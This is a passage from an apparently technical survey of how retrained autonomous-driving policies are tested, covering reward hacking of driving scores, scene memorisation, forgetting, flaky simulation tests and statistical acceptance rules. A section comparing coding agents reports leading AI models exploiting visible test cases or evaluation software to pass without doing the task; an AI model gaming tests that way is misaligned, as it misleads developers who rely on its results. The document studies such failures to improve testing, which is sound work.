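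The researchers also recorded nine drives by the reference driver on the track and had all three models plan from the images. ReCogDrive's collision-free rate rose from 0.781 to 0.989 after the open-loop rounds. AutoVLA's rose from 0.559 to 0.740, but its progress in the controls fell from 0.969 to 0.629, and it braked unnecessarily in 12.8% of the checks, above the limit used to select a version in simulation. LAW braked unnecessarily in every control check, as it had before the simulated training, although that training had stopped the behavior in simulation.

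## Ways to pass the tests without driving better

A policy's test results can improve while its driving doesn't. When Luo and colleagues left out the control scenarios, ReCogDrive avoided more collisions because it planned to stop beside parked vehicles, whether or not anybody was behind them. Training improves whatever the developer measures through the change to the policy that is easiest to find, which may not improve the driving.

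### Reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the term for cases where optimising a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the real goal, leads to poor results on the goal itself. Their formal definition compares two rewards over a set of policies. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

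Leaving something out of a reward is not always harmful. In the paper's example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy reward that counts only the attic gives a higher score for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the other two are worth more. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom sometimes rates unequal results as equal but never reverses their order.

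The PDM score is a proxy for good driving. Suppose one policy keeps to its lane past a row of parked vans on a bend and covers 80% of the reference distance, while another covers the full distance in the oncoming lane. If neither comes close to a collision, the careful policy scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92, and the other scores 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may choose actions at random with any probabilities, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. A practical driving score is unlikely to meet either condition. But under their definition, a pair of rewards is hackable if it ranks any two policies in opposite orders, whether or not training would move from the better policy to the worse one. A definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, quoted in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*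 (2025), suits retraining better. Under it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward for some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference. For a retrained driving policy, the natural reference is the version before retraining.

### Stopping and crawling

A stationary car rarely causes a collision, and slowing down is easier to learn than judging when to slow down. The PDM score only partly penalises stopping. A car stopped on a clear road loses its marks for progress but keeps the rest, so it scores (0 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.58. A policy that gets full marks whenever it doesn't crash beats the stationary car only if it crashes in fewer than 42% of scenes. That is easy in ordinary traffic, but in a training set made up of the policy's own failures, stopping everywhere can raise the score at first.

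*Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* shows that driving slowly may add little safety. This 2025 paper trained a planner on rewards alone, without human examples. With only safety terms in the reward, the planner made little progress and scored 72.0 on the extended PDM score. Adding a reward for progress raised the score to 82.4, while the collision term hardly changed, from 98.6 to 98.4.

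Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, found stalling in simulated traffic rather than in a driving policy. Their model generates paths for road users, and an engineer can steer it towards a higher score for safety, map compliance, speed or acceleration. The speed score subtracts points for moving or turning fast, so a vehicle that never moves scores best. Steering raised the speed score by 51.3 in an early version of the model and by 8.15 in the final version. The early version seemed about six times as responsive, but its vehicles drove at only 61% of the recorded speed, compared with 94.7% in the final version.

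Stalled vehicles, those moving less than 10 centimetres per time step, made up 75.9% of vehicles in the early version and 65.1% in the final one. Both figures are high, probably because many recorded vehicles are parked or waiting. Steering for speed raised the final model's share by only about two percentage points. Longer training, or other changes made at the same time, more likely ended the stalling than the smoother way of assigning safety labels that Lu, Zhu and Wang present as the remedy. A version without the smoother labels, trained as long as the final model, kept 94% of the recorded speed.

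A policy can also get good safety marks by stalling, even if it wasn't trained to get them. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) explains that the simulator HUGSIM scores safety and comfort at each step, then multiplies the average by the share of the route completed. In HUGSIM, the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot scored best of seven models on avoiding collisions and on time to collision. But it often stalled and completed only 22% of the route on average, so its overall score was the lowest.

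Testers can detect all of these cases by measuring distance or speed along with safety. A policy sometimes has a good reason to make less progress, such as a pedestrian in the road, so the test is more precise if testers pair each scenario with a control in which the pavement is empty and the policy has no good reason to drive slowly.

### A penalty that cannot reward slowing

The openpilot result comes from Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, who retrained the system for a driving competition in NVIDIA's simulator AlpaSim and came third. They ruled out one way of crawling in the training method itself. Their clearance penalty applies when any part of the planned path brings the car within 0.3 metres of a road edge or another road user. At a clearance of $d$ metres, it is

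$$L = \max(0,\; 0.3 - d)$$

Ordinarily, training could reduce this penalty by moving the path sideways or by ending it before the obstacle. Gao and colleagues pass on only the sideways part of the correction. If $n$ is a unit vector at right angles to the path, training in effect pushes each planned position $p$ by

$$\Delta p \propto -\,n\,\big(n^{\top}\nabla_p L\big)$$

The penalty can therefore bend the path but not shorten it. The training targets don't slow the car either. They come from a program with access to the map, which corrects the steering to bring the car back to its lane and only ever raises the planned speed. A separate set of rules controls the speed, using openpilot's own estimate of the vehicle ahead.

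Gao and colleagues tested the policy on 433 reconstructed scenes with replayed traffic. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least 4 metres from its route. Otherwise the score rises in proportion to the distance the car covers, reaching full marks at 80% of the distance the human driver covered.

| Version | Score | Scenes scoring zero | Left road or route | Front collisions |
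|---|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot as shipped | 0.377 | 247 | 132 | 38 |
| After training on human logs | 0.766 | 91 | 56 | 15 |
| Lao Siji | 0.907 | 35 | 16 | 15 |
| Lao Siji without the rule for the vehicle ahead | about 0.76 | 103 | 19 | 76 |

Closed-loop training greatly improved steering but left front collisions unchanged. The policy never learned to brake better, and when the researchers switched off the rule for the vehicle ahead, front collisions rose fivefold. In 31 of the 35 collisions where the timing could be compared, the policy was ahead of the human driver, by a median of two seconds. Slowing down might have prevented many of these. Front collisions in scenes with pedestrians near the path stayed at five or six. When there is no room to steer around the pedestrian behind the van, this penalty can't teach the policy anything useful.

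The experiment doesn't show that the restriction was necessary, because Gao and colleagues didn't test whether a policy would crawl if it were trained with a penalty that could shorten the path. Removing the clearance penalty from some of the training samples made no measurable difference to the final policy, because most of the training effect came from the steering corrections. The scoring alone also discourages crawling, since a car that covers only 40% of the human's distance gets half marks.

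### Memorising scenes

If a policy practises the same few hundred scenes many times, training can raise its reward by fitting it to features found only in those scenes. Figures in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) allow a rough check of this. The researchers trained five driving models on a Waymo score that compares a plan with up to three paths rated by people. They used 338 of the 438 rated sequences for reinforcement learning and held out the other 100.

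Curious-VLA's score rose by only 0.15 on the held-out sequences but by 1.33 on the full set, which includes the training sequences. If every sequence counts equally, its score on the training sequences must have risen by about 1.7, more than ten times the held-out gain. The paper's own model, DIAL, gained 0.52 on the held-out sequences and, by the same calculation, about 1.5 on the training sequences. ReCogDrive gained about 0.3 on both, so the gap isn't inevitable, although ReCogDrive improved less than DIAL on the held-out sequences.

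Memorising would produce a gap like this, but the gap doesn't show what the models learned. They may have adjusted to particular streets or to the tastes of the people who rated them. If anything, the comparison understates the gap, because the researchers chose each model's version by its held-out score. A developer can check for memorising by holding out whole drives, so that neighbouring moments from one drive don't end up in both the training and held-out data. The developer can also move the pedestrian to another street, or have her step out earlier or later on the same one, to test whether the policy reacts to her or to the street.

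### Traffic that cannot react

Replayed cars repeat their recorded movements however aggressively the policy drives, so they never close a gap in response to it. Training can therefore reward the policy for running a red light just after the recorded cross traffic has passed. The policy also gets no practice in judging how much aggression other drivers would tolerate, because the recorded drivers never brake for it.

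Lao Siji's test scenes show how replay can remove the incentive for correct behaviour. The scoring ignores traffic lights, and a replayed vehicle may rear-end a car that stops on time but sets off late. Gao and colleagues tried making the policy stop and wait exactly as the human driver had, and the score didn't measurably improve. This is evidence of a poor incentive, but they didn't count how often the policy exploited it.

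Other results suggest that the problem is sometimes small. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examined Plan-R1, a planner trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised its closed-loop score by 3.4 points out of 100 in replayed nuPlan traffic and by 6.7 points in reactive traffic. If the planner had mainly learned to exploit cars that can't react, its score would probably have risen more in replayed traffic.

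Reactive traffic can create the reverse problem. If simulated drivers always brake for a car in front of them, a policy can learn to force its way in and rely on them to prevent the collision. This is plausible, but none of these studies measures it. A developer could check by recording how hard the other vehicles brake and by running the same policy among several kinds of simulated drivers. If the policy passes the test with only one kind, that result should be investigated further.

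### Gaps in the score

A score can also leave out something that matters. The original PDM score penalises crashes and leaving the road, including errors that measuring the distance from a human path would miss. In an example from KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), safely slowing from 100 to 70 km/h produces an average path error of 18.75 metres, while swerving off the road produces one of 0.90 metres. A simplified NAVSIM score ranks the two correctly, giving the slowdown 0.70 and the swerve 0. But the original PDM score still allows several other shortcuts, and the extended version prevents only some of them.

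| Shortcut, without a collision | Original PDM score | Extended PDM score |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still on a clear road | keeps 0.58 | loses the marks for progress |
| Driving in the oncoming lane | no loss | penalised by a multiplied term |
| Running a red light | no loss | penalised by a multiplied term |
| Straddling two lanes | no loss | loses the marks for lane keeping |
| Breaking the speed limit | no loss | no loss |
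| Passing 20 centimetres to the side of a standing pedestrian | no loss | no loss |

Zhu and colleagues tested whether driving in the wrong direction changes the PDM score. They shifted planned paths sideways into oncoming lanes, kept the speeds the same, and compared 42 pairs of plans that matched on everything the score measures. The wrong-way plans went an average of 8.8 metres against traffic, and the average difference in PDM score was 0.00002.

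They then compared published models before and after optimisation. The DiffusionDrive row compares two released versions, which may differ in ways other than the reinforcement learning. All figures are out of 100.

| Model | PDM score | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Extended PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion parameters | 86.3 → 90.5 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 83.4 → 85.4 |
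| ReCogDrive, 8 billion parameters | 86.9 → 90.3 | 98.0 → 97.4 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 84.2 → 85.9 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 90.9 | 98.1 → 96.8 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 85.2 → 85.5 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 71.5 → 81.2 |

In the first three rows, the PDM score rose while driving direction and lane keeping got worse. On the extended score, which includes driving direction and lane keeping, ReCogDrive kept a little under half of its gain and DiffusionDrive kept almost none. On this evidence, the models don't meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the extended score didn't fall. But the results show that part of a gain can come at the expense of something the score leaves out.

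NoRD improved on every measure in the table. Zhu and colleagues point out that it started from a much lower score, so it had more room to improve. It also picks its plans from a fixed list of human paths, which probably contains few that go the wrong way.

Pass-or-fail limits leave another gap. Only 0.14% of the evaluations failed the comfort term, so it can hardly distinguish a smooth plan from a jerky one. NAVSIM also has a simulated controller follow the plan and scores the resulting motion, which is smoother than the plan. After reinforcement learning, the smaller ReCogDrive's average peak acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s² in its plans but only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s² in the simulated motion. Another controller might smooth less. When Zhu and colleagues changed how a closed-loop simulator carried out the plans, some gains from optimisation turned into losses.

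The Waymo score checks a plan only at three and five seconds, so the plan can stray between those times. It also counts only the best match among the rated paths, so a model can learn whichever path is easiest to copy. Lu, Huang and colleagues changed the training reward to check every second from one to five and to weight the paths by their ratings. But they report results on the original score, which can't show whether the plans stray at the other times.

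Developers can close a known gap by adding a term to the reward. *RAPiD* (2026) uses a PDM reward with added penalties for speeding and following too closely, and keeps the official benchmark scores for the final evaluation. To find unknown gaps, developers need measures not used in training and people to watch the drives. A gap may also lie outside the driving itself. As *KE:SAI* notes, a policy can do well on NAVSIM while taking too long to produce a plan, and slow planning may have contributed to the poor track results of Luo and colleagues' closed-loop version.

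### Flaws in rebuilt images

A reconstructed street can contain clues that a real one lacks. An inserted pedestrian may have sharper edges than her surroundings, and the image gets blurrier as the car leaves the recorded path. A policy could learn to brake for sharp edges or to steer back whenever the image blurs. These habits would earn reward in simulation without helping on a real street.

Nobody seems to have measured how much driving policies rely on such clues, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In Luo and colleagues' track recordings, ReCogDrive kept its gains on real images, which suggests it does not rely heavily on the clues. LAW went back to braking unnecessarily, which may mean it depended on rendered images, although the camera and surroundings also differed. Lao Siji improved in two simulators it had not trained in, but both also use reconstructed scenes and may share the same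 flaws.

A direct test would be to give the policy a real photograph and a rendering from the same position and compare its plans. If the plans differ, the rendering is affecting the driving. Inserting harmless objects, as Theodoridis and colleagues did, can show whether the policy brakes in response to the editing rather than to a hazard.

### One benchmark or six

A model optimised for a single benchmark can take several of these shortcuts at once, because the benchmark's roads, cameras, traffic and scoring stay the same. DrivoR, the model in *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026), proposes several paths and picks one by predicting the score a rule-based grader would give each. Gao and colleagues ran DrivoR and other published models on four benchmarks without changing their weights.

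| Model | NAVSIM (PDM score) | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
| KE:SAI's model, trained in AlpaSim | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |

DrivoR ranks first on NAVSIM but no better than third on any of the closed-loop benchmarks. However, unlike the last two models, it had never trained in AlpaSim, and it was tested with unfamiliar cameras. KE:SAI's model also received points from the recorded route, and Lao Siji's training recordings overlap with 68 of Odyssey's 100 routes. The table is good evidence that a high NAVSIM score doesn't by itself ensure good closed-loop results, but it doesn't show whether DrivoR's lower rankings come from exploiting the NAVSIM score or from unfamiliar test conditions.

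KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (November 2026) describes existing fully open driving models as specialists that either use a single benchmark or need separately tuned weights for each. To avoid this, KE:SAI trained one camera-based policy with 68 million parameters and ran the same weights on six benchmarks. Training used about 1,800 hours of public recordings and took less than a day on a machine with eight processors. In AlpaSim, the policy did better than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, which had trained on 80,000 hours of driving.

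The training recipe limits two shortcuts common in imitation learning. A policy can predict most human driving by keeping its current speed, and it can steer by following the route points it receives, even if one lies off the road. The policy therefore first learns perception without its speed or the route points. It receives the speed in a second stage and the points in a third. Even then, training hides each of the three points 91% of the time, so about 75% of the samples contain none ($0.91^3 \approx 0.75$).

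KE:SAI reports that the policy performs on par with the best published policies on all six benchmarks, among those trained purely by imitation and without benchmark-specific tuning. One set of weights can therefore compete with other general policies across six tests, but the comparison doesn't show how much a policy gains from being tuned to a benchmark, or whether that gain reflects better driving.

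A developer could find out by tuning the general policy for one benchmark and retesting it on the other five. Lao Siji comes close to this experiment. Training, mostly in AlpaSim, raised its HUGSIM score from 0.182 to 0.460 and its extended NAVSIM score from 80.5 to 88.7, so a lot of what it learned was also useful outside AlpaSim. But before this training, the shipped version often stalled and couldn't take a route as input, so almost any training that taught it to follow a route would have helped.

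There is also evidence that a policy can do well on a benchmark without training on it. *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, by Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, reports near-record results on planning benchmarks for agents trained only against copies of themselves on synthetic maps.

### The comparison with coding agents

AI systems that write software can also pass tests without doing the task. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, cites a report by the testing organisation METR in which leading models exploited visible test cases or the evaluation software itself. If a unit test expects the answer 12 for a certain input, a program can return 12 for that input and be wrong for all others. A driving policy that brakes only at one memorised van has the same fault, and new tests can expose both.

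Shortcuts arise differently in driving policies than in coding agents. A coding agent may be able to read the tests, and sometimes change them, while it works. A driving policy can't look up the pass conditions, because its inputs are camera images and its own speed. Its shortcut develops over many training steps because runs that happened to use it scored higher. Hiding the scoring code therefore makes no difference as long as training still uses the score.

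A reviewer can often spot a special case in source code, but not in a policy's weights. A memorised driving response is also rarely tied to one exact input, because the images change slightly with every approach. It may work at speeds and positions close to those in the test but fail when they differ more, so testing a few mild variants can miss the memorisation.

### Overfitting by developers

A policy's test score can be misleading even if the policy has learned nothing improper, because developers also use scores to decide which failures to fix, which methods to keep and which version to submit. Gao and colleagues say that they selected Lao Siji's training recipe, speed rules and submitted version on the same 433 scenes that they use to report its score. The policy couldn't have memorised those scenes, because none of them was in the training data, but the developers had seen the results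 many times. Lao Siji's third place on the competition's private test is better evidence.

That competition limits what developers can learn from the test. According to KE:SAI, one of the organisers, it uses thousands of private scenes from ten countries and gives every team the same fixed number of submissions. New scenes can reveal when a policy has memorised old ones or its developers have overfitted it to them. But they can't reveal gaps in the scoring, because if the score doesn't include driving direction, a policy won't be penalised for driving the wrong way on new streets either.

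Developers can also neglect a skill by prioritizing the most frequent failures. Before closed-loop training, the models that Gao and colleagues tested left the road or the route at least two and a half times as often as they hit something in front. So the researchers worked on steering, the quickest way to a better score, and left braking to the existing rules. The policy raised its score to 0.907 without exploiting the test, but it still hit something in front as often as before.

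## Keeping earlier tests passed after each round of training

Training a policy on new failures can make it fail scenarios it used to pass. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it may have made World Engine's small policy unstable after several rounds. A developer who retrains a policy repeatedly needs ways to limit forgetting and a rule for deciding when a new version has forgotten too much.

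### Why new training undoes old behaviour

Let $L_{\text{van}}$ and $L_{\text{merge}}$ measure how badly the policy drives in the van scenario and in a motorway merge. A training step on the van scenario moves the weights against the gradient of $L_{\text{van}}$, the direction in which that error rises fastest. With a small step size $\eta$, the effect on merging is approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{merge}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{merge}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{van}}$$

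Training on the parked-van scenario also improves merging if the gradients for the two scenarios point in similar directions, and makes it worse if they point in opposing directions. Suppose the network responds in much the same way to any large vehicle beside the car. Training it to slow down next to a parked van then also makes it hesitate next to a lorry when merging onto the motorway, where it should speed up. The training doesn't correct this because the van scenario contains no merging.

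When reinforcement learning continued beyond two passes, the driving model in *MindDrive* (2025) dropped from a 55.09% success rate to 45.12% on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA. The paper attributes the drop to forgetting, which is plausible, but a lower total doesn't show which skills the model lost. A developer needs a list of the scenarios that the earlier version passed to identify them.

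Some losses may not show up on such a list. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) uses 900,000 questions about rare situations to examine what general vision-language models forget when developers fine-tune them for driving. It attributes some cases where ReCogDrive overlooked an obstacle to this kind of forgetting. A test suite that contains only common obstacles would miss this loss.

### Regression and progression tests

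A new version of the driving software has to keep passing the regression tests. Applied Intuition pairs these with progression tests, which cover things the software can't do yet. Engineers run progression tests nightly or hourly and expect many to fail for a long time, so a failure doesn't block a change.

The van scenario would start as a progression test. Once a version passes it reliably, the developer can make it a regression test and keep it in the training set for later versions. The policy may memorise the scenarios it trains on, so it is safer to train on some variants and use others from the same family as regression tests.

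### How much two planners forgot

*ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting in two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, which receive the positions of other road users instead of camera images. Each planner trained on seven groups of recorded scenarios, one group after another. Because the planners learned by imitation, the results may not carry over exactly to reinforcement learning.

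They compared four ways of updating the planners. The first retrained all the weights. The second froze the network and trained only adapters, small added layers with 1.6% as many weights as PlanTF and 0.6% as many as Diffusion Planner. The third used adapters with replay, which mixed in 512 stored examples from each earlier group. The fourth used adapters with gradient projection, which removed the part of each update that would most affect the response to earlier inputs.

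The closed-loop test had 56 nuPlan scenarios, eight from each group. To pass, a planner had to avoid causing a collision, stay on the road, drive in the right direction and make at least 20% of the expected progress. Before the updates, PlanTF passed 32 scenarios and Diffusion Planner passed 48. The table compares each planner's final version with its original. The score is nuPlan's overall driving score, from 0 to 1.

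| Update method | PlanTF: passes lost / gained | PlanTF: score | Diffusion Planner: passes lost / gained | Diffusion Planner: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | – | 0.528 | – | 0.823 |
| All weights | 19 / 4 | 0.258 | 14 / 3 | 0.538 |
| Adapters only | 12 / 4 | 0.378 | 28 / 2 | 0.318 |
| Adapters with replay | 9 / 5 | 0.454 | 1 / 2 | 0.828 |
| Adapters with projection | 9 / 3 | 0.406 | 1 / 3 | 0.832 |

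Training only a small part of the model did not reliably keep earlier tests passed. When only adapters were trained, Diffusion Planner failed twice as many previously passed tests as it did after full retraining. Most of the damage came from training on the last group, labelled "stationary". When Li, Mao and colleagues reversed the order, putting this group first, the next update largely repaired the damage, and the planner finished at 0.776. They had left out the weight averaging used for the original planner, and this omission may have contributed to the damage.

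Replay prevented nearly all of this damage when the group came last, although the stored examples made up less than 1% of the training data. It helped PlanTF less, perhaps partly because replay began only with the second group and never included the data from PlanTF's original training. The first update alone caused 44% to 93% of the loss PlanTF showed just after learning each group. A developer who still has the original data should probably replay it from the first round, as Luo and colleagues did with ordinary driving.

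Forgetting caused only part of the loss. When the researchers retrained all of PlanTF's weights on the seven groups together, it scored 0.480, far better than 0.258 but still below the original. Something else in the data or the training method must also have lowered its score.

The 56 scenarios were also too few to detect small losses. On them, Diffusion Planner with replay or projection seemed to match the original, but on 630 scenarios it scored 0.820 with replay and 0.829 with projection, compared with 0.851 for the original.

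### Keeping the old policy available

A developer can also keep the old policy and use the new training only where it helps. In *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) froze a driving model and used reinforcement learning to train several sets of adapters on its hardest cases, about 1% of the training data. On the road, the system would use the adapters to estimate how uncertain the new policy is, and return to the original policy if the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. With the threshold they chose, this happened in half of the test cases.

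The original model had a PDM score of 87.0. Reinforcement learning without further imitation raised it only to 87.9, and the model made slightly less progress than before. Adding imitation raised the score to 89.7, and adding the option of returning to the original policy raised it to 91.6. The model trained with the full method forgot 41% fewer cases than the one trained by applying reinforcement learning to the whole planner.

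Liu and colleagues also tried elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It preserved general driving well but left the largest number of hard cases unsolved. A penalty for departing from the old policy, like World Engine's KL penalty, involves the same tradeoff. Switching back to the old policy for some cases avoids this tradeoff only if the system can tell which cases the new policy handles better. These results also cover only single four-second plans, so they don't show what happens when a vehicle switches between policies while driving.

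### Tests that change their result by chance

An unchanged policy can pass a simulated test on one run and fail it on the next. Engineers call such tests flaky. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran the same driving model ten times on each of the 220 Bench2Drive routes. The number of violations varied between runs on 96 routes, or 43.6%. Some of that variation was between one collision and two, so fewer than 96 routes switched between pass and fail. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, they tested a different driving model, and only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky.

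Most differences between runs began when the simulator set up the scene, and small ones could grow. In one run of a motorway scenario, another car pulled ahead of the ego vehicle and cut in, causing a severe crash that ended the test. In another run, the car cut in while still slightly behind, the impact was milder, and the ego vehicle finished the route. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that road users in repeated CARLA runs could be up to 59 centimetres from their average path, which is more than half of the one-metre margin in the pedestrian rule.

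The driving software can add its own variation. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, studied Apollo, whose planner always gives the same output for the same input but receives messages from other modules at slightly different times in each run. Among 6,158 scenarios, 187 had collisions in some runs but not others. In one of them, Apollo avoided the collision in 16 of 20 runs. Other policies choose their outputs partly at random, which *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) treats as a separate source of variation. By contrast, when Li, Mao and colleagues repeated 2,048 nuPlan tests with fixed random seeds, none of the results changed.

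*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) removed flaky tests, which made up 1% to 5% of the total, from its dataset. That makes sense for a study of test selection, but a developer who did the same could hide a weakness in the policy. If a policy crashes in 4 of 20 runs of a scenario, the scenario is probably near the limit of what the policy can handle, and the 20% failure rate is worth recording.

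Measuring such rates for a whole suite is slow. The CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each. At that speed, running 1,000 scenarios ten times would take one machine about 90 days.

Huai and colleagues recorded the planner's inputs during a failed run and tested the planner on those inputs alone instead of repeating the full simulation. This reproduced all 658 collision failures in their study and took 44% to 78% less time. However, the recorded inputs fix the vehicle's position, so a new version that would have slowed down earlier still starts from the position the old version had reached. The test can therefore reproduce a bad decision but can't show that a new version would avoid the crash.

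### Comparing two versions on the same scenarios

Suppose a developer runs an old and a new version on the same 1,000 scenarios. The new version passes 18 that the old one failed and fails 9 that the old one passed. The other 973 results are the same, so they don't help to decide which version is better. If both versions were equally good, each of the 27 changes would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven in either direction:

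$$p = 2\sum_{k=18}^{27}\binom{27}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{27} \approx 0.12$$

The net gain of nine is therefore weak evidence that the new version is better in general. A split of 19 to 8 would give a p-value of 0.052, and 20 to 7 would give 0.019. Pairing the results still helps a lot, because treating the two sets as unrelated samples, with pass rates of 90.0% and 90.9%, would give a p-value of about 0.5.

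The calculation assumes that the scenarios are independent. If all 18 gains are variants of the van scenario, they may reflect a single improvement, and the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In that case, it is better to count scenario families, or to resample whole families when estimating the uncertainty.

The p-value also doesn't measure whether the nine new failures matter. If the simulator gives the same result every time, the new version certainly fails those nine scenarios, but if results vary between runs, some of the failures may be due to chance. When both versions pass a scenario 80% of the time and each is run once, the probability that the old version passes and the new one fails is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. A suite with 56 such scenarios would produce about nine new failures even if the policy had not changed.

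The developer should therefore run each of the nine scenarios several more times with both versions. Only the new runs should count, because the developer chose these scenarios based on their first results. If the old version passes a scenario in 20 of 20 runs and the new version in 3 of 20, the new version has become worse at that scenario. The developer should also watch the failures, since nine slow merges call for a different response than nine collisions with pedestrians.

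Chance in training also affects which scenarios a planner passes. Li, Mao and colleagues trained planners twice with the same method but different random seeds, and the two versions got different results on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. On average, a single update to PlanTF changed the result in more than a quarter of the scenarios outside the group it was being trained on, though the overall pass rate on those scenarios fell by at most six percentage points. So retraining with another seed may fix some of the nine failures and cause others.

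### Deciding whether to accept a new version

The simplest acceptance rule requires a higher total score. It would accept the version with 18 gains and 9 losses even if all nine losses were collisions with pedestrians and all the gains were smoother lane changes. Rejecting any version that loses even one pass would block nearly all of them. Li, Mao and colleagues tested the final planners from 24 series of updates in two kinds of traffic, and 46 of the 48 results included at least one lost pass.

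A more practical rule is to reject a new version for certain failures, such as hitting a pedestrian whom the released version reliably avoids, and to use a total score for the rest. But flaky tests make this rule hard to apply. If the suite has 500 scenarios in which a single failure means rejection, and each fails by chance in 1% of runs, an unchanged policy has a 99% chance of being rejected. If the developer instead runs each scenario five times and rejects the policy only when it fails the same scenario at least three times, that chance falls to about 0.5%. However, a new version that hits the pedestrian in 20% of runs would still pass that scenario 94% of the time. For the most serious failures, the developer needs enough runs to compare the failure rates of the two versions.

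The measured loss also depends on which earlier version is used for comparison. If each version may lose 1% of its predecessor's passes, ten rounds can lose almost 10% even though every round meets the rule. A developer can prevent this by also comparing each candidate with the version on the road. Across 12 series of updates, the planner PlanTF lost 116 passes and gained 117 in earlier groups, compared with its results just after learning each group. Compared with the original version, it lost 146 and gained 56 across all groups.

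The rule for approving a new version should use closed-loop results. A rule that required a smaller open-loop path error would have approved 6 of the 12 final PlanTF versions, and all six scored worse than the original in closed loop.

### How a test suite ages

A test suite that gains a scenario for every failure gradually fills with near-duplicates. If 300 of 1,000 scenarios involve parked vans, a small improvement on those can hide worse driving at junctions in the overall score. Developers can group scenarios by cause and give each group a fixed share of the score. If every recent version has passed a scenario, they can run it less often, but if they deleted it, they could no longer use it to check whether the policy had lost the skills it tests.

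Old tests can also depend on an old simulator. Osikowicz and colleagues report a known fault in the collision detection of the CARLA version they used. Fixing it could change test results even if the policy stays the same. Moving to another simulator can change more, and Agrawal and colleagues note that drone developers have to rewrite their scenarios by hand for each simulator. When the simulator changes, a developer can run the released policy in both the old and new simulators. Any difference in results beyond the usual variation between runs then comes from the simulator, and the developer can set new reference results before testing the next policy.

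Some tests eventually contradict each other. Suppose an early test requires the car to pass a parked van at 5 m/s or more to avoid delaying traffic, and a later test requires it to slow to 4.5 m/s or less in case a pedestrian is behind the van. If the two streets look the same until the pedestrian appears, no policy can reliably pass both tests, and each round of training may fix one and break the other. This can look like forgetting, but replay won't solve it. Somebody has to decide which speed is right and withdraw or rewrite the other test. The developer should record the reason and rerun the released version on the revised suite, since removing a failed test raises the pass rate even if the policy hasn't improved.

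## What a passed test suite shows about untested situations

A test suite specifies what a policy must do only in the scenarios it contains. Suppose three policies pass every parked-van scenario. The first slows down beside anything that could hide a person, the second only beside parked vehicles, and the third only on narrow streets like those in the suite. They would behave differently beside a hedge or on a wide avenue, but their test results are identical. Adding a failed scenario to the suite rules out only the policies that fail that scenario.

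The developer needs a reason beyond the passed tests to expect the policy to pass in untested situations. Complete verification provided such a reason for some of Corsi and colleagues' tiny networks, but driving policies are far larger. The evidence for driving policies is mostly statistical, and its strength depends on how the developer chose the test scenarios.

### Fresh scenarios drawn at random

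The simplest evidence comes from scenarios drawn at random from the traffic the policy is meant for, after training has ended. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, give the standard calculation. If the policy fails $k$ of $n$ scenarios, the upper limit $\varepsilon$ on its failure rate, at confidence $1-\delta$, solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\varepsilon^{j}(1-\varepsilon)^{n-j} = \delta$$

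The left side is the chance that a policy with failure rate $\varepsilon$ would fail $k$ scenarios or fewer. With no failures it is just $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so 300 passes in 300 give a 95% limit of

$$\varepsilon = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

One failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 scenarios without a failure.

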